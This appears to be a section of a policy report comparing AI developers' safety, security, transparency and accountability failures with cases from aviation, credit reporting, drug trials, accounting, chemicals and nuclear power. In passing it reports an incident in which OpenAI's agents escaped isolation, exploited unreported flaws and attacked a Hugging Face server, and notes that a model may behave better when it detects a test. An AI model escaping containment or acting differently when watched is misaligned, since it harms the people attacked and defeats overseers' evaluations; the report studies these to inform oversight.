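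A failure can be classified both by type, which describes why it happened, and by category, which describes the duty the company broke. The grid below does this for invented examples, with the types as columns and the four categories as rows.

| | Institutional | Procedural | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Executives launch a model without funding the tests | Policy requires tests of the final version, but the testers' instructions allow an earlier one | A tester skips a required test |
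| Security | Management refuses to pay for monitoring | Policy says to stop a test if a model gets online, but nobody trains the night staff | The isolation software fails |
| Transparency | Executives decide to hide a bad result | Policy requires a system card at release, but the launch checklist omits it | An employee uploads the wrong version |
| Accountability | Nobody has the job of approving releases | Policy names an approver, but the release software doesn't ask for approval | The approver forgets to record a decision |

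The grid works as a description because every cell has a plausible example, but filling it in for a real company is harder. The Hugging Face intrusion clearly belongs in the security row, but its column is uncertain. The escape looks like a performance failure, because the isolation didn't hold. But two weeks earlier, on-call staff had let a test continue after an alert. That was a procedural failure if OpenAI had a rule for stopping tests but hadn't trained them in it, a performance failure if they knew the rule and ignored it, and an institutional failure if the leadership had never decided who could stop a test. OpenAI's later promise to clarify who can pause such activity suggests an institutional failure but doesn't prove one. An assessor should report the category as a finding and the type as a probable cause, with its own level of confidence.

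Some of the grid's categories overlap. If nobody at a company has the job of approving releases, that accountability failure is also institutional almost by definition, so an assessor who totals the rows and columns separately will count it twice. The grid also handles fraud poorly. The study classes Theranos and FTX as institutional failures, defined by a "lack of executive commitment", which understates the crimes their leaders committed. Intent deserves a separate note, because a careless company may only need better procedures, while a dishonest one needs outsiders to check its records.

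The types also don't cover regulators' mistakes, although Tkeshelashvili and Saade list lapses by regulators among the key failures in the Lehman Brothers and Boeing cases. Such lapses belong in a comparison of regulatory systems, not of companies.

### Measures that carry over

| Measure | Why it carries over | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting deadline | An hour is the same length in every industry | Different events start the clock |
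| Inspection frequency | Anyone can count visits | One inspector reads documents, another searches the building |
| Share of duties met | It works for any list of testable duties | One list is much more demanding |
| Time to detection | It runs from the start of a failure to its discovery | Failures that nobody discovers never enter the figures |
| Penalty as a share of revenue | It allows for the size of the company | One figure is a legal maximum, the other a penalty somebody paid |

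Comparing a legal maximum with an actual penalty can produce very large ratios. Facebook's $5 billion civil penalty after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which settled a whole case, was 5,000 times SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. An assessor should compare maximums with maximums and actual penalties with actual penalties, then divide each by revenue.

Deaths per unit of use, a standard measure in transport, doesn't work for AI. Airlines can count flights and passengers, but AI has no agreed unit of use. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 10 deaths in a year among 500 million users, who each have 200 conversations. That is one death per 50 million users or one per 10 billion conversations, and a writer can choose whichever compares better with the figure for flights. Developers also don't publish consistent usage figures, and courts often have to decide whether a chatbot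 caused a particular death.

The worst harms are an even bigger problem for this measure, because they haven't happened. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by the end of 2026 the industry has had about four years without a catastrophe. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of four such years would be (1 − risk)^4, which falls to 5% when the yearly risk is about 53%. The record can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 53%. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The record is even less informative than this calculation suggests, because four years with weaker models are poor evidence about the stronger ones that replace them.

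### How fast companies must report

The Code of Federal Regulations sets the deadlines below for nuclear power reactors (*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*), aviation (*Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*) and drugs already on the market. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers data breaches, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K covers listed companies. The legal website Counsel Stack reproduces the section of California law on reporting.

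| Field | Deadline | What triggers it | Must somebody or something suffer harm first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear emergencies, US | 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency | No |
| Other nuclear events, US | 4 or 8 hours | For example, a shutdown that the plant's operating limits require (4 hours), or a seriously degraded safety barrier (8 hours) | No |
| Aviation, US | Immediately, with a written report within 10 days of an accident | Death, serious injury or substantial damage, or a listed incident such as a failure of the flight controls | No |
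| Marketed drugs, US | 15 calendar days | The company first receives information about a reaction that is both serious and unexpected | Yes |
| Personal data breaches, EU | 72 hours | The company becomes aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | No |
| Listed companies' cyber incidents, US | 4 business days | The company decides that the incident matters to investors | No, if it is likely to matter |
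| Frontier AI, California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | Usually |
| Frontier AI elsewhere | 72 hours in New York (from 2027) and Illinois; 2 to 15 days under the EU Code | Depends on the text | Depends on the text |

California gives AI developers 15 days to report, which is longer than the nuclear and aviation deadlines but the same as the deadline for drug companies. The rules differ more in what triggers a report. An aircraft operator must notify the authorities immediately of damage to other people's property above $25,000. California normally requires a report of property damage alone only if the damage results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with a threshold of $1 billion, 40,000 times as high.

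A short reporting deadline can leave the authorities knowing less if it applies to only a few kinds of failure. Suppose an industry has 100 safety failures a year, 10 of which injure someone. A rule that requires companies to report every failure within 15 days produces 100 reports. A rule that requires a report within 24 hours, but only after an injury, produces 10, and the authorities miss the warnings from the other 90 failures. Anyone comparing deadlines should also estimate how many actual failures each rule would cover.

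How much discretion a company has over when its reporting period starts also matters. A listed company's four days start only when it decides that an incident is material, although it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. Drug companies have less discretion, because their reporting period starts when they receive the information.

A reporting trigger can also be too broad. In 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2000) changed its reporting rules to cut reports of events with "little or no safety significance". The rule dated from 1983, so the regulator could judge from 17 years of reports which events were trivial. California's lawmakers narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident before the state had received any reports. If the state's first yearly summary lists few incidents, that could therefore be because the models are safe or because the definition is narrow.

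Duties after the first report also differ. A nuclear operator must keep the regulator informed during the event, including about any plant behaviour it doesn't understand. An aircraft operator has to preserve the wreckage, recordings and internal documents. SB 53's reporting section makes updates optional and doesn't require a developer to preserve evidence. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal run by the California Office of Emergency Services, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

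The nuclear rows may soon need checking again because the US regulator proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing and oversight rules in July 2026 (*NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades*, 2026).

### Less regulated than restaurants?

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, has said that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". He told Fortune (2025) that a new sandwich shop near Times Square has to satisfy the authorities before selling its first sandwich, while an AI company can release a model without asking anyone. He wants "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it, as drug companies must do with new drugs.

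His claim concerns one duty, official approval before the first sale. The table adds four others. Restaurant rules vary by location, so the second column describes a typical case.

| Duty | US restaurant | US frontier developer, December 2025 | Large developer in California, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get official approval before the first sale | Yes, usually a health permit | No | No |
| Admit official inspectors regularly | Yes | No | No |
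| Publish a safety framework | No | Voluntary | Yes |
| Report serious safety incidents to the state | Depends on local rules | No specific duty | Yes, under a narrow definition |
| Protect staff who report catastrophic risks | General employment law only | General employment law only | Yes, for staff who assess or manage critical safety incidents |

Tegmark's 2025 claim still holds for approval and inspection. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but private auditors will do them. His claim is out of date for the other three duties in California, where SB 53 took effect a few weeks after the *Fortune* interview. A restaurant doesn't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, so whether AI developers are "less regulated" now depends on which duties a person counts.

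Tegmark also told *Fortune* that the industry was "basically not regulated at all", which was too strong even then. Tkeshelashvili and Saade list federal laws on housing, credit, age discrimination and health privacy that can apply to AI systems. A tutoring company settled a federal lawsuit in 2023 over software that automatically rejected older job applicants. Since May 2024, Utah has required businesses to disclose their use of AI in some cases. But these laws deal with discrimination, privacy and deception, and none of them addresses whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

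Tegmark's statement also accused the companies of lobbying against binding standards. That accusation is harder to make against the whole industry since OpenAI asked in August 2026 for SB 53 to be extended to models in testing. His wider worry has better support, as Axios wrote in July 2026 that the companies' voluntary system had begun eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

Restaurants would fail the second step of the procedure because they share almost nothing with frontier AI. That doesn't undermine Tegmark's argument, which relies on the difference. If the authorities require approval for a business that might give people food poisoning, they have more reason to require it for one that might cause a catastrophe. The argument's weak point is inspection, because health inspectors know what a dirty kitchen looks like, but nobody has an agreed test for a safe frontier model.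 Without one, official approval could be arbitrary or automatic. This is a good reason to develop tests before requiring approval, but it doesn't show that approval is a bad idea.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

AI developers can object that their industry is young, and that aviation and nuclear power had decades to learn from accidents. This is a fair defence when a duty depends on experience, such as predicting how often a new safeguard will fail, but a poor one when any company could copy the practice from an older industry in a week, such as naming the person who approves a release or recording who can stop a test. It also doesn't excuse a company for breaking a promise it wrote itself. Where age does matter, an assessor can compare AI with the older industry at a similar stage, although that industry's early rules may have been bad.

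A related objection is that people understand AI failures less well than mechanical ones. Tkeshelashvili and Saade raise a version of it themselves, noting that regulated industries such as finance and health care usually have clear definitions of safety, while "safety" in AI is more ambiguous and the opacity of the models makes it hard to design rules. If a valve sticks, an engineer can usually find out why, but a developer may not be able to explain why a model attacked a server. Assessors should therefore have low confidence in comparisons of performance failures when the model itself failed. The objection has little force against comparisons of institutional and procedural failures, because an assessor doesn't need to understand a neural network to find out whether staff answered an alarm. Poor understanding is also a reason to report more, which is why the nuclear rule covers behaviour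 that the operator can't explain.

The hardest objection to answer is that writers choose historical cases for their notoriety. Tkeshelashvili and Saade say they examined some of the "most consequential" compliance failures. They found poor transparency and oversight in almost all of them, but they didn't study companies that avoided disaster, so the cases can't show that poor oversight makes disaster more likely.

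Studying only the companies that failed can't show whether poor oversight makes failure more likely, because that also depends on how common poor oversight is among companies that didn't fail. Suppose that 11 of 1,000 companies failed badly, and that 9 of the 11 had poor oversight. If 600 of the 1,000 had poor oversight, 1.5% of those failed (9 of 600), compared with 0.5% of the others (2 of 400), so the failure rate was three times as high among companies with poor oversight. If 820 had poor oversight, the rate was about 1.1% in both groups, so oversight made no difference.

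Famous cases are useful for learning how a failure develops, such as how engineers' warnings get lost before they reach the person who decides. They can't show how common such failures are, or whether AI developers have more of them. For that, an assessor needs a selection rule that doesn't depend on fame, such as every enforcement action by one regulator in one year, along with some similar companies that had no trouble. The assessor should also check how settled each case is. When the study came out in December 2024, it listed three of its eleven cases under ongoing inquiries and marked their classification as only possible. It would also be unfair to compare a famous AI case, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, with an average year at a nuclear plant, or Chernobyl with an average year at OpenAI.

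## Failures in six other industries set beside those of AI developers

Investigators and researchers have studied failures in aviation, consumer credit, drug research, accounting, chemicals and nuclear power closely enough for an assessor to compare them with those of AI developers. Boeing and Equifax are notorious single cases, while the figures on drug research and accounting cover many trials and audits. The chemical and nuclear industries show when companies can police each other.

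### Safety: Boeing checks its own aircraft

An American manufacturer has to show that a new aircraft meets federal safety regulations before airlines can fly it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in certain conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

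The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff based on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing wasn't legally required to share the result.

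Boeing employees also worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. In 2013 they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds and, within hours, asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. In a company survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

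Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, also found that they had followed the established process. But the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the arrangement didn't make the company's representatives independent enough. This is the clearest example of compliance with an inadequate standard, though an imperfect one, because Boeing also knowingly delivered aircraft in which a sensor warning included in the approved design didn't work.

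Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing's penalties before the crashes were much smaller. In 2015 it paid $12 million to settle several FAA enforcement cases and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it broke the terms.

Congress then restricted how the FAA delegates safety work. According to the House Transportation Committee's summary of the new law, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), the FAA can't let a manufacturer certify a critical design feature until the agency has validated the assumptions about how people will react to it. Since 2022 the FAA has also had to approve each new representative. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the law forbids undue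 pressure on representatives and repeals parts of a 2018 act that had encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

Taking tests away from the manufacturer doesn't guarantee independent results, however. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was recertifying the aircraft.

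Employees who test an AI developer's models are in a similar position. They judge whether a product is dangerous while their employer wants to launch it, and they know about results that outsiders haven't seen. The MCAS redesign also resembles a developer changing a model after the safety tests. But Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, which could refuse to certify the aircraft. No American regulator has to approve a frontier model before release, so the testers have no comparable authority to report to.

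Self-testing is defensible because manufacturers know their designs best, and the inspector general noted that the FAA had historically maintained an excellent safety record while delegating work for decades. AI developers have the same advantage in expertise. The better lesson from Boeing is to protect the people who do the tests and make the company disclose unfavourable results. Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation's detailed software records as a model for AI, but records alone wouldn't have been enough here, because Boeing had recorded the 10-second result and the FAA still needed to see it.

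Differences in the technology also limit the comparison. An engineer can feed an aircraft's MCAS a false sensor reading and observe its response, which will be the same in a test as in flight. Evaluators can't rule out that a frontier model behaves better in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

### Security: Equifax misses a warning

Equifax collects financial information about consumers and sells credit reports. A federal regulation, the Safeguards Rule, required it to have a comprehensive programme to keep that information secure. In 2017 attackers accessed the personal data of at least 145.5 million people in the United States, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress.

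On 8 March 2017, a government cybersecurity team publicly identified a flaw in Apache Struts, a set of tools for building websites. Equifax sent the warning to its system administrators, but the mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for installing the fix didn't get it. A week later the company scanned its network for the flaw but missed it on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. Attackers began exploiting the flaw on that website on 13 May, 66 days after the warning.

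The attackers also found usernames and passwords that Equifax had stored without encryption, which let them move from three databases to another 48. They ran about 9,000 queries and took the data out in small amounts over encrypted connections. Equifax had a device for inspecting such traffic, but the device's digital certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach, so it let the traffic through unexamined. On 29 July, after 76 days, an administrator replaced the certificate and soon noticed signs of the attack.

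Equifax's chief executive learned of the breach on 31 July, two days after its discovery. The House Oversight Committee (2018) reported that the chief information officer delivered the news, while GAO names the chief security officer. The public heard on 7 September, 40 days after the discovery. GAO relied heavily on documents and interviews from Equifax and didn't independently verify the company's security controls. An official inquiry can therefore rest partly on company statements, although Equifax had little reason to invent such embarrassing mistakes.

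In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million and up to $700 million over its data breach. EPIC's *Equifax Data Breach*, a privacy group's archive, also gives the upper figure. That is about $4.80 for each of the 145.5 million people affected, but roughly a fifth of Equifax's 2018 revenue. No AI developer has paid a comparable amount for a security failure.

The nearest AI case is the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI staff had spotted early signs of trouble that apparently didn't reach the leaders who needed them. At both companies, somebody received a useful warning and the organisation failed to act on it properly. An assessor can test for this without learning any sensitive details by asking a developer for its last ten urgent security warnings, with when each one arrived, when it reached somebody who could fix the problem, and when that person acted.

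The two failures differ technically. Equifax could have installed an existing fix, whereas OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody had previously reported. OpenAI also had to contain its own models rather than keep out intruders. The Equifax breach is more comparable to the theft of model weights. However, text records are small enough for thieves to remove a little at a time, whereas the weights of a frontier model are usually so large that strict limits on outgoing data can make them much harder to steal.

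Although the technologies differ, California's rules for AI developers share a weakness with the federal data-security rules that applied to Equifax. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce the Safeguards Rule but had no power to examine Equifax routinely, so it typically had to wait for an incident. The Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection could examine large credit-reporting companies but had no authority over the Safeguards Rule. In California, the Attorney General can sue an AI developer that breaks its security promises, but no state inspector regularly checks whether the developer keeps them.

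After the Equifax breach, three of the company's government customers, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service, assessed its security and changed their contracts, including the requirements for reporting future breaches. The IRS also cancelled one contract. Government agencies that buy AI services could demand similar terms before anything goes wrong.

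### Transparency: clinical trials without results

A drug company that publishes only its successful trials can make a useless drug look good. In 2007, Congress therefore required sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, normally within a year of collecting the data on the main outcome. Detailed regulations followed in January 2017.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked whether sponsors obeyed the reporting requirement. For their *Lancet* study, *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, they downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified every trial due to report, leaving out those with permission to delay. They counted a trial as compliant if its sponsor had submitted results within the year, even if the register's staff were still checking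 them.

| Outcome for the 4,209 trials due to report | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The median delay from the end of data collection to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

Reporting was not much better in a later, narrower group of trials. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with results due in 2019 or 2020. Sponsors had submitted results late for 12 trials and not at all for 25, so just over half broke the rules. The NIH had taken little action and had continued to fund researchers who hadn't reported. These figures can't be used to show a trend since the *Lancet* study, because the two groups of trials are different.

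The law allows large fines, but their size hardly matters if sponsors don't expect to pay them. If a sponsor ignores a formal notice for 30 days, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek up to $10,000 a day, before adjustments for inflation. A year of such fines would come to $3.65 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. But the FDA didn't send its first notice until April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful and hadn't fined anybody.

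Lack of enforcement probably explains only part of the failure to report on time. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for sponsors outside industry and the US government, and almost 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few, although none of these groups faced fines. Large sponsors can employ people who know the rules and track the deadlines, which a small university team often can't. The study had no comparison group that faced fines, so it can't show how much penalties would have helped.

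This gives some reason to expect better from frontier developers, which have many lawyers. The most similar failure in AI is a late or missing system card, as with Grok 4. Public criticism may have worked in that case. Anyone could see that a famous model had no card, and xAI began publishing cards on time before SB 53 required it.

Missing test results are much harder to notice in AI development than in clinical trials. Sponsors have to register a trial soon after the first participant joins, so researchers can list the trials that should have reported and count the missing ones. AI developers have no equivalent register. If a developer runs 50 safety tests and publishes the 30 most flattering results, outsiders can't tell that 20 are missing. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) suggests a related safeguard: developers would record predictions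 about a model's capabilities before training it and compare them with the results afterwards. A confidential register of planned safety tests would be a simple extension of this idea.

A one-year deadline would be far too long for AI. A drug stays chemically the same while researchers finish their paper, but an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. This technological difference makes prompt enforcement more important for AI than for drugs.

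### Accountability: who audits the auditors

Investors rely on outside auditors to check a company's accounts. Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits with complicated deals, while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In November 2001 Enron reduced its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. A US Senate investigation in 2002 found that Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, of which $27 million was for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen risked losing both kinds of income if it challenged Enron's accounts.

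At the time, accounting firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte & Touche reviewed Andersen around the time of Enron's collapse and gave it a clean report. Congress replaced this system for listed companies in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board sets auditing standards, inspects audits and can fine or ban auditors. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

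Every year, PCAOB inspectors visit audit firms with more than 100 listed clients. At least once every three years, they visit the other firms that audit listed companies. The board publishes the share of reviewed audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

| Year of inspection | Audits with this deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
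| 2024 | 39% |

The rate for the four largest firms was lower, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These rates are high for a profession with detailed standards and more than 20 years of inspections, but they don't mean that 39% of listed companies published false accounts. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and accounts can be correct even if the auditor didn't check them properly.

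High deficiency rates could mean that the inspections don't work, or that inspectors are good at finding problems. To separate the two, Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors in countries that refused to let it inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. This suggests that the possibility of inspection makes auditors more willing to deliver bad news.

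Nobody knows the equivalent deficiency rate for AI evaluators, because the state audit laws haven't produced any inspection results yet. If a fifth of the audits inspected at the largest accounting firms lack sufficient evidence, an assessor shouldn't assume that AI evaluators, who have newer methods and less time, do better. The closest parallel to Andersen's conflict of interest is Accenture's work as an evaluator at Anthropic, its business partner, though nobody has shown that Accenture ignored a problem.

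Manheim and colleagues praise financial auditing for giving outsiders extensive internal access without publishing a company's secrets. They also propose a permanent board that keeps revising the standards for AI audits. Experience in accounting supports that proposal only in part, because the PCAOB needs a detailed standard before it can call an audit deficient.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its financial reports personally. Wilfully certifying a false report can lead to 20 years in prison. SB 53 doesn't require any executive to certify a system card. Legislators could add that duty without solving a technical problem, although it would be harder to enforce than the financial one. An accountant can check most sales against invoices and bank records, while a safety report includes predictions about what a model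 will do in untested situations.

### Two industries that policed themselves

AI developers often prefer shared voluntary rules to government regulation. The American chemical and nuclear industries both adopted such rules after disasters, and researchers have judged the results very differently.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that its members had to adopt. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the government's inventory of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for each plant's size and type of business.

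Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their type of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without following its principles. At the time, members didn't need an outside auditor to confirm that they followed them.

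Two later studies of Responsible Care by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, both from 2013 and covering 1988 to 2001, found that it worked against accidents but not pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms other people. If that is right, voluntary AI rules should work better against theft of model weights, which hurts the developer directly, than against harms that fall mainly on the public.

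The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every American company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to it. INPO sends teams of specialists, including staff from other operators, to examine each plant about every two years. The teams watch people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and grade the plant. INPO presents the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

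The grades also affect the cost of insurance, and operators know that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) argues that this combination made INPO effective. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere would threaten them all. They also share financial risk. Kierans and colleagues explain that federal law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the insurance available to the industry, part of which comes from payments that every reactor operator must make after a large accident.

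The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The shutdown stopped the plant from earning money, which gave INPO's criticism much more influence. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and senior executives soon left.

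INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the damage in time. American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, but the regulator tightened its own rules in the same period, and there are no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison. This makes it harder to show how much of the improvement INPO caused, although the case for the way it works is strong.

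| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Voluntary AI schemes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the companies themselves | Teams that include staff from other operators | The companies, or evaluators they choose |
| Cost of a bad result | Little beyond reputation | Pressure from other chief executives and dearer insurance | Little beyond reputation |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Could enforce pollution laws, but not the programme | Can shut a plant down | No American agency that licenses frontier models |
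| Relationship between members | Many competing companies | Few direct competitors when INPO began | A few fierce competitors |

The White House accord and the industry's Frontier Model Forum therefore look more like early Responsible Care than INPO. Embedded evaluators are a step towards INPO because they see work inside the company, but each developer chooses its own evaluators, and no shared body grades all developers by the same method.

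Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster at one would probably bring tougher rules for all. They can also learn from each other's failures, as Anthropic did when it searched its old tests for intrusions after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the nuclear operators who founded INPO mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could show each other their methods without losing customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Google's unreleased model would learn things that Google has spent billions of dollars to discover. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors who don't work for competitors and a regulator willing to act on what they find.

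### The six cases side by side

In the table, a difference is a matter of rules if legislators or the industry could remove it without a technical breakthrough, and a matter of technology if it would remain even under the other industry's laws.

| Case | What went wrong, and how it came out | Consequence | Nearest AI case | Difference from the rules | Difference from the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
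| Boeing, safety | Company staff checked the design but didn't pass on a dangerous test result; two crashes led to inquiries | 346 deaths, a worldwide grounding and limits on delegation | Developers test their own models | Aircraft need official approval; US frontier models don't | An aircraft can't recognise a test and behave differently |
| Equifax, security | A warning missed the right staff; an administrator found the breach after 76 days | A settlement of up to $700 million | Early warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion | Small, because regulators mostly act after an incident in both fields | Equifax had a fix available; OpenAI's agents used unknown flaws |
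| Clinical trials, transparency | Sponsors posted 40.9% of results on time; researchers checked a public register | Few formal notices and no fines by the end of 2024 | Late system cards and unpublished tests | Sponsors must register trials; developers needn't register safety tests | Models change much faster than drugs |
| Enron, accountability | A well-paid auditor approved misleading accounts; the company corrected them shortly before its collapse | A new regulator that inspects auditors | Evaluators with other business at the developer | Accountants have an inspector and binding standards; AI evaluators mostly don't | Accounts can be checked against past transactions; safety reports also predict behaviour |
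| Responsible Care, self-regulation | Members cut pollution more slowly than non-members; researchers compared emissions | No automatic penalty | Voluntary AI commitments | Small, because both began without strong sanctions | Emissions are easier to measure than the risk from a model |
| INPO, self-regulation | Generally effective, though it missed the damage at Davis-Besse | Grades that affect insurance and reputation | Embedded evaluators | A regulator can close a nuclear plant; no US agency licenses frontier models | Engineers understand reactors better than anyone understands frontier models |
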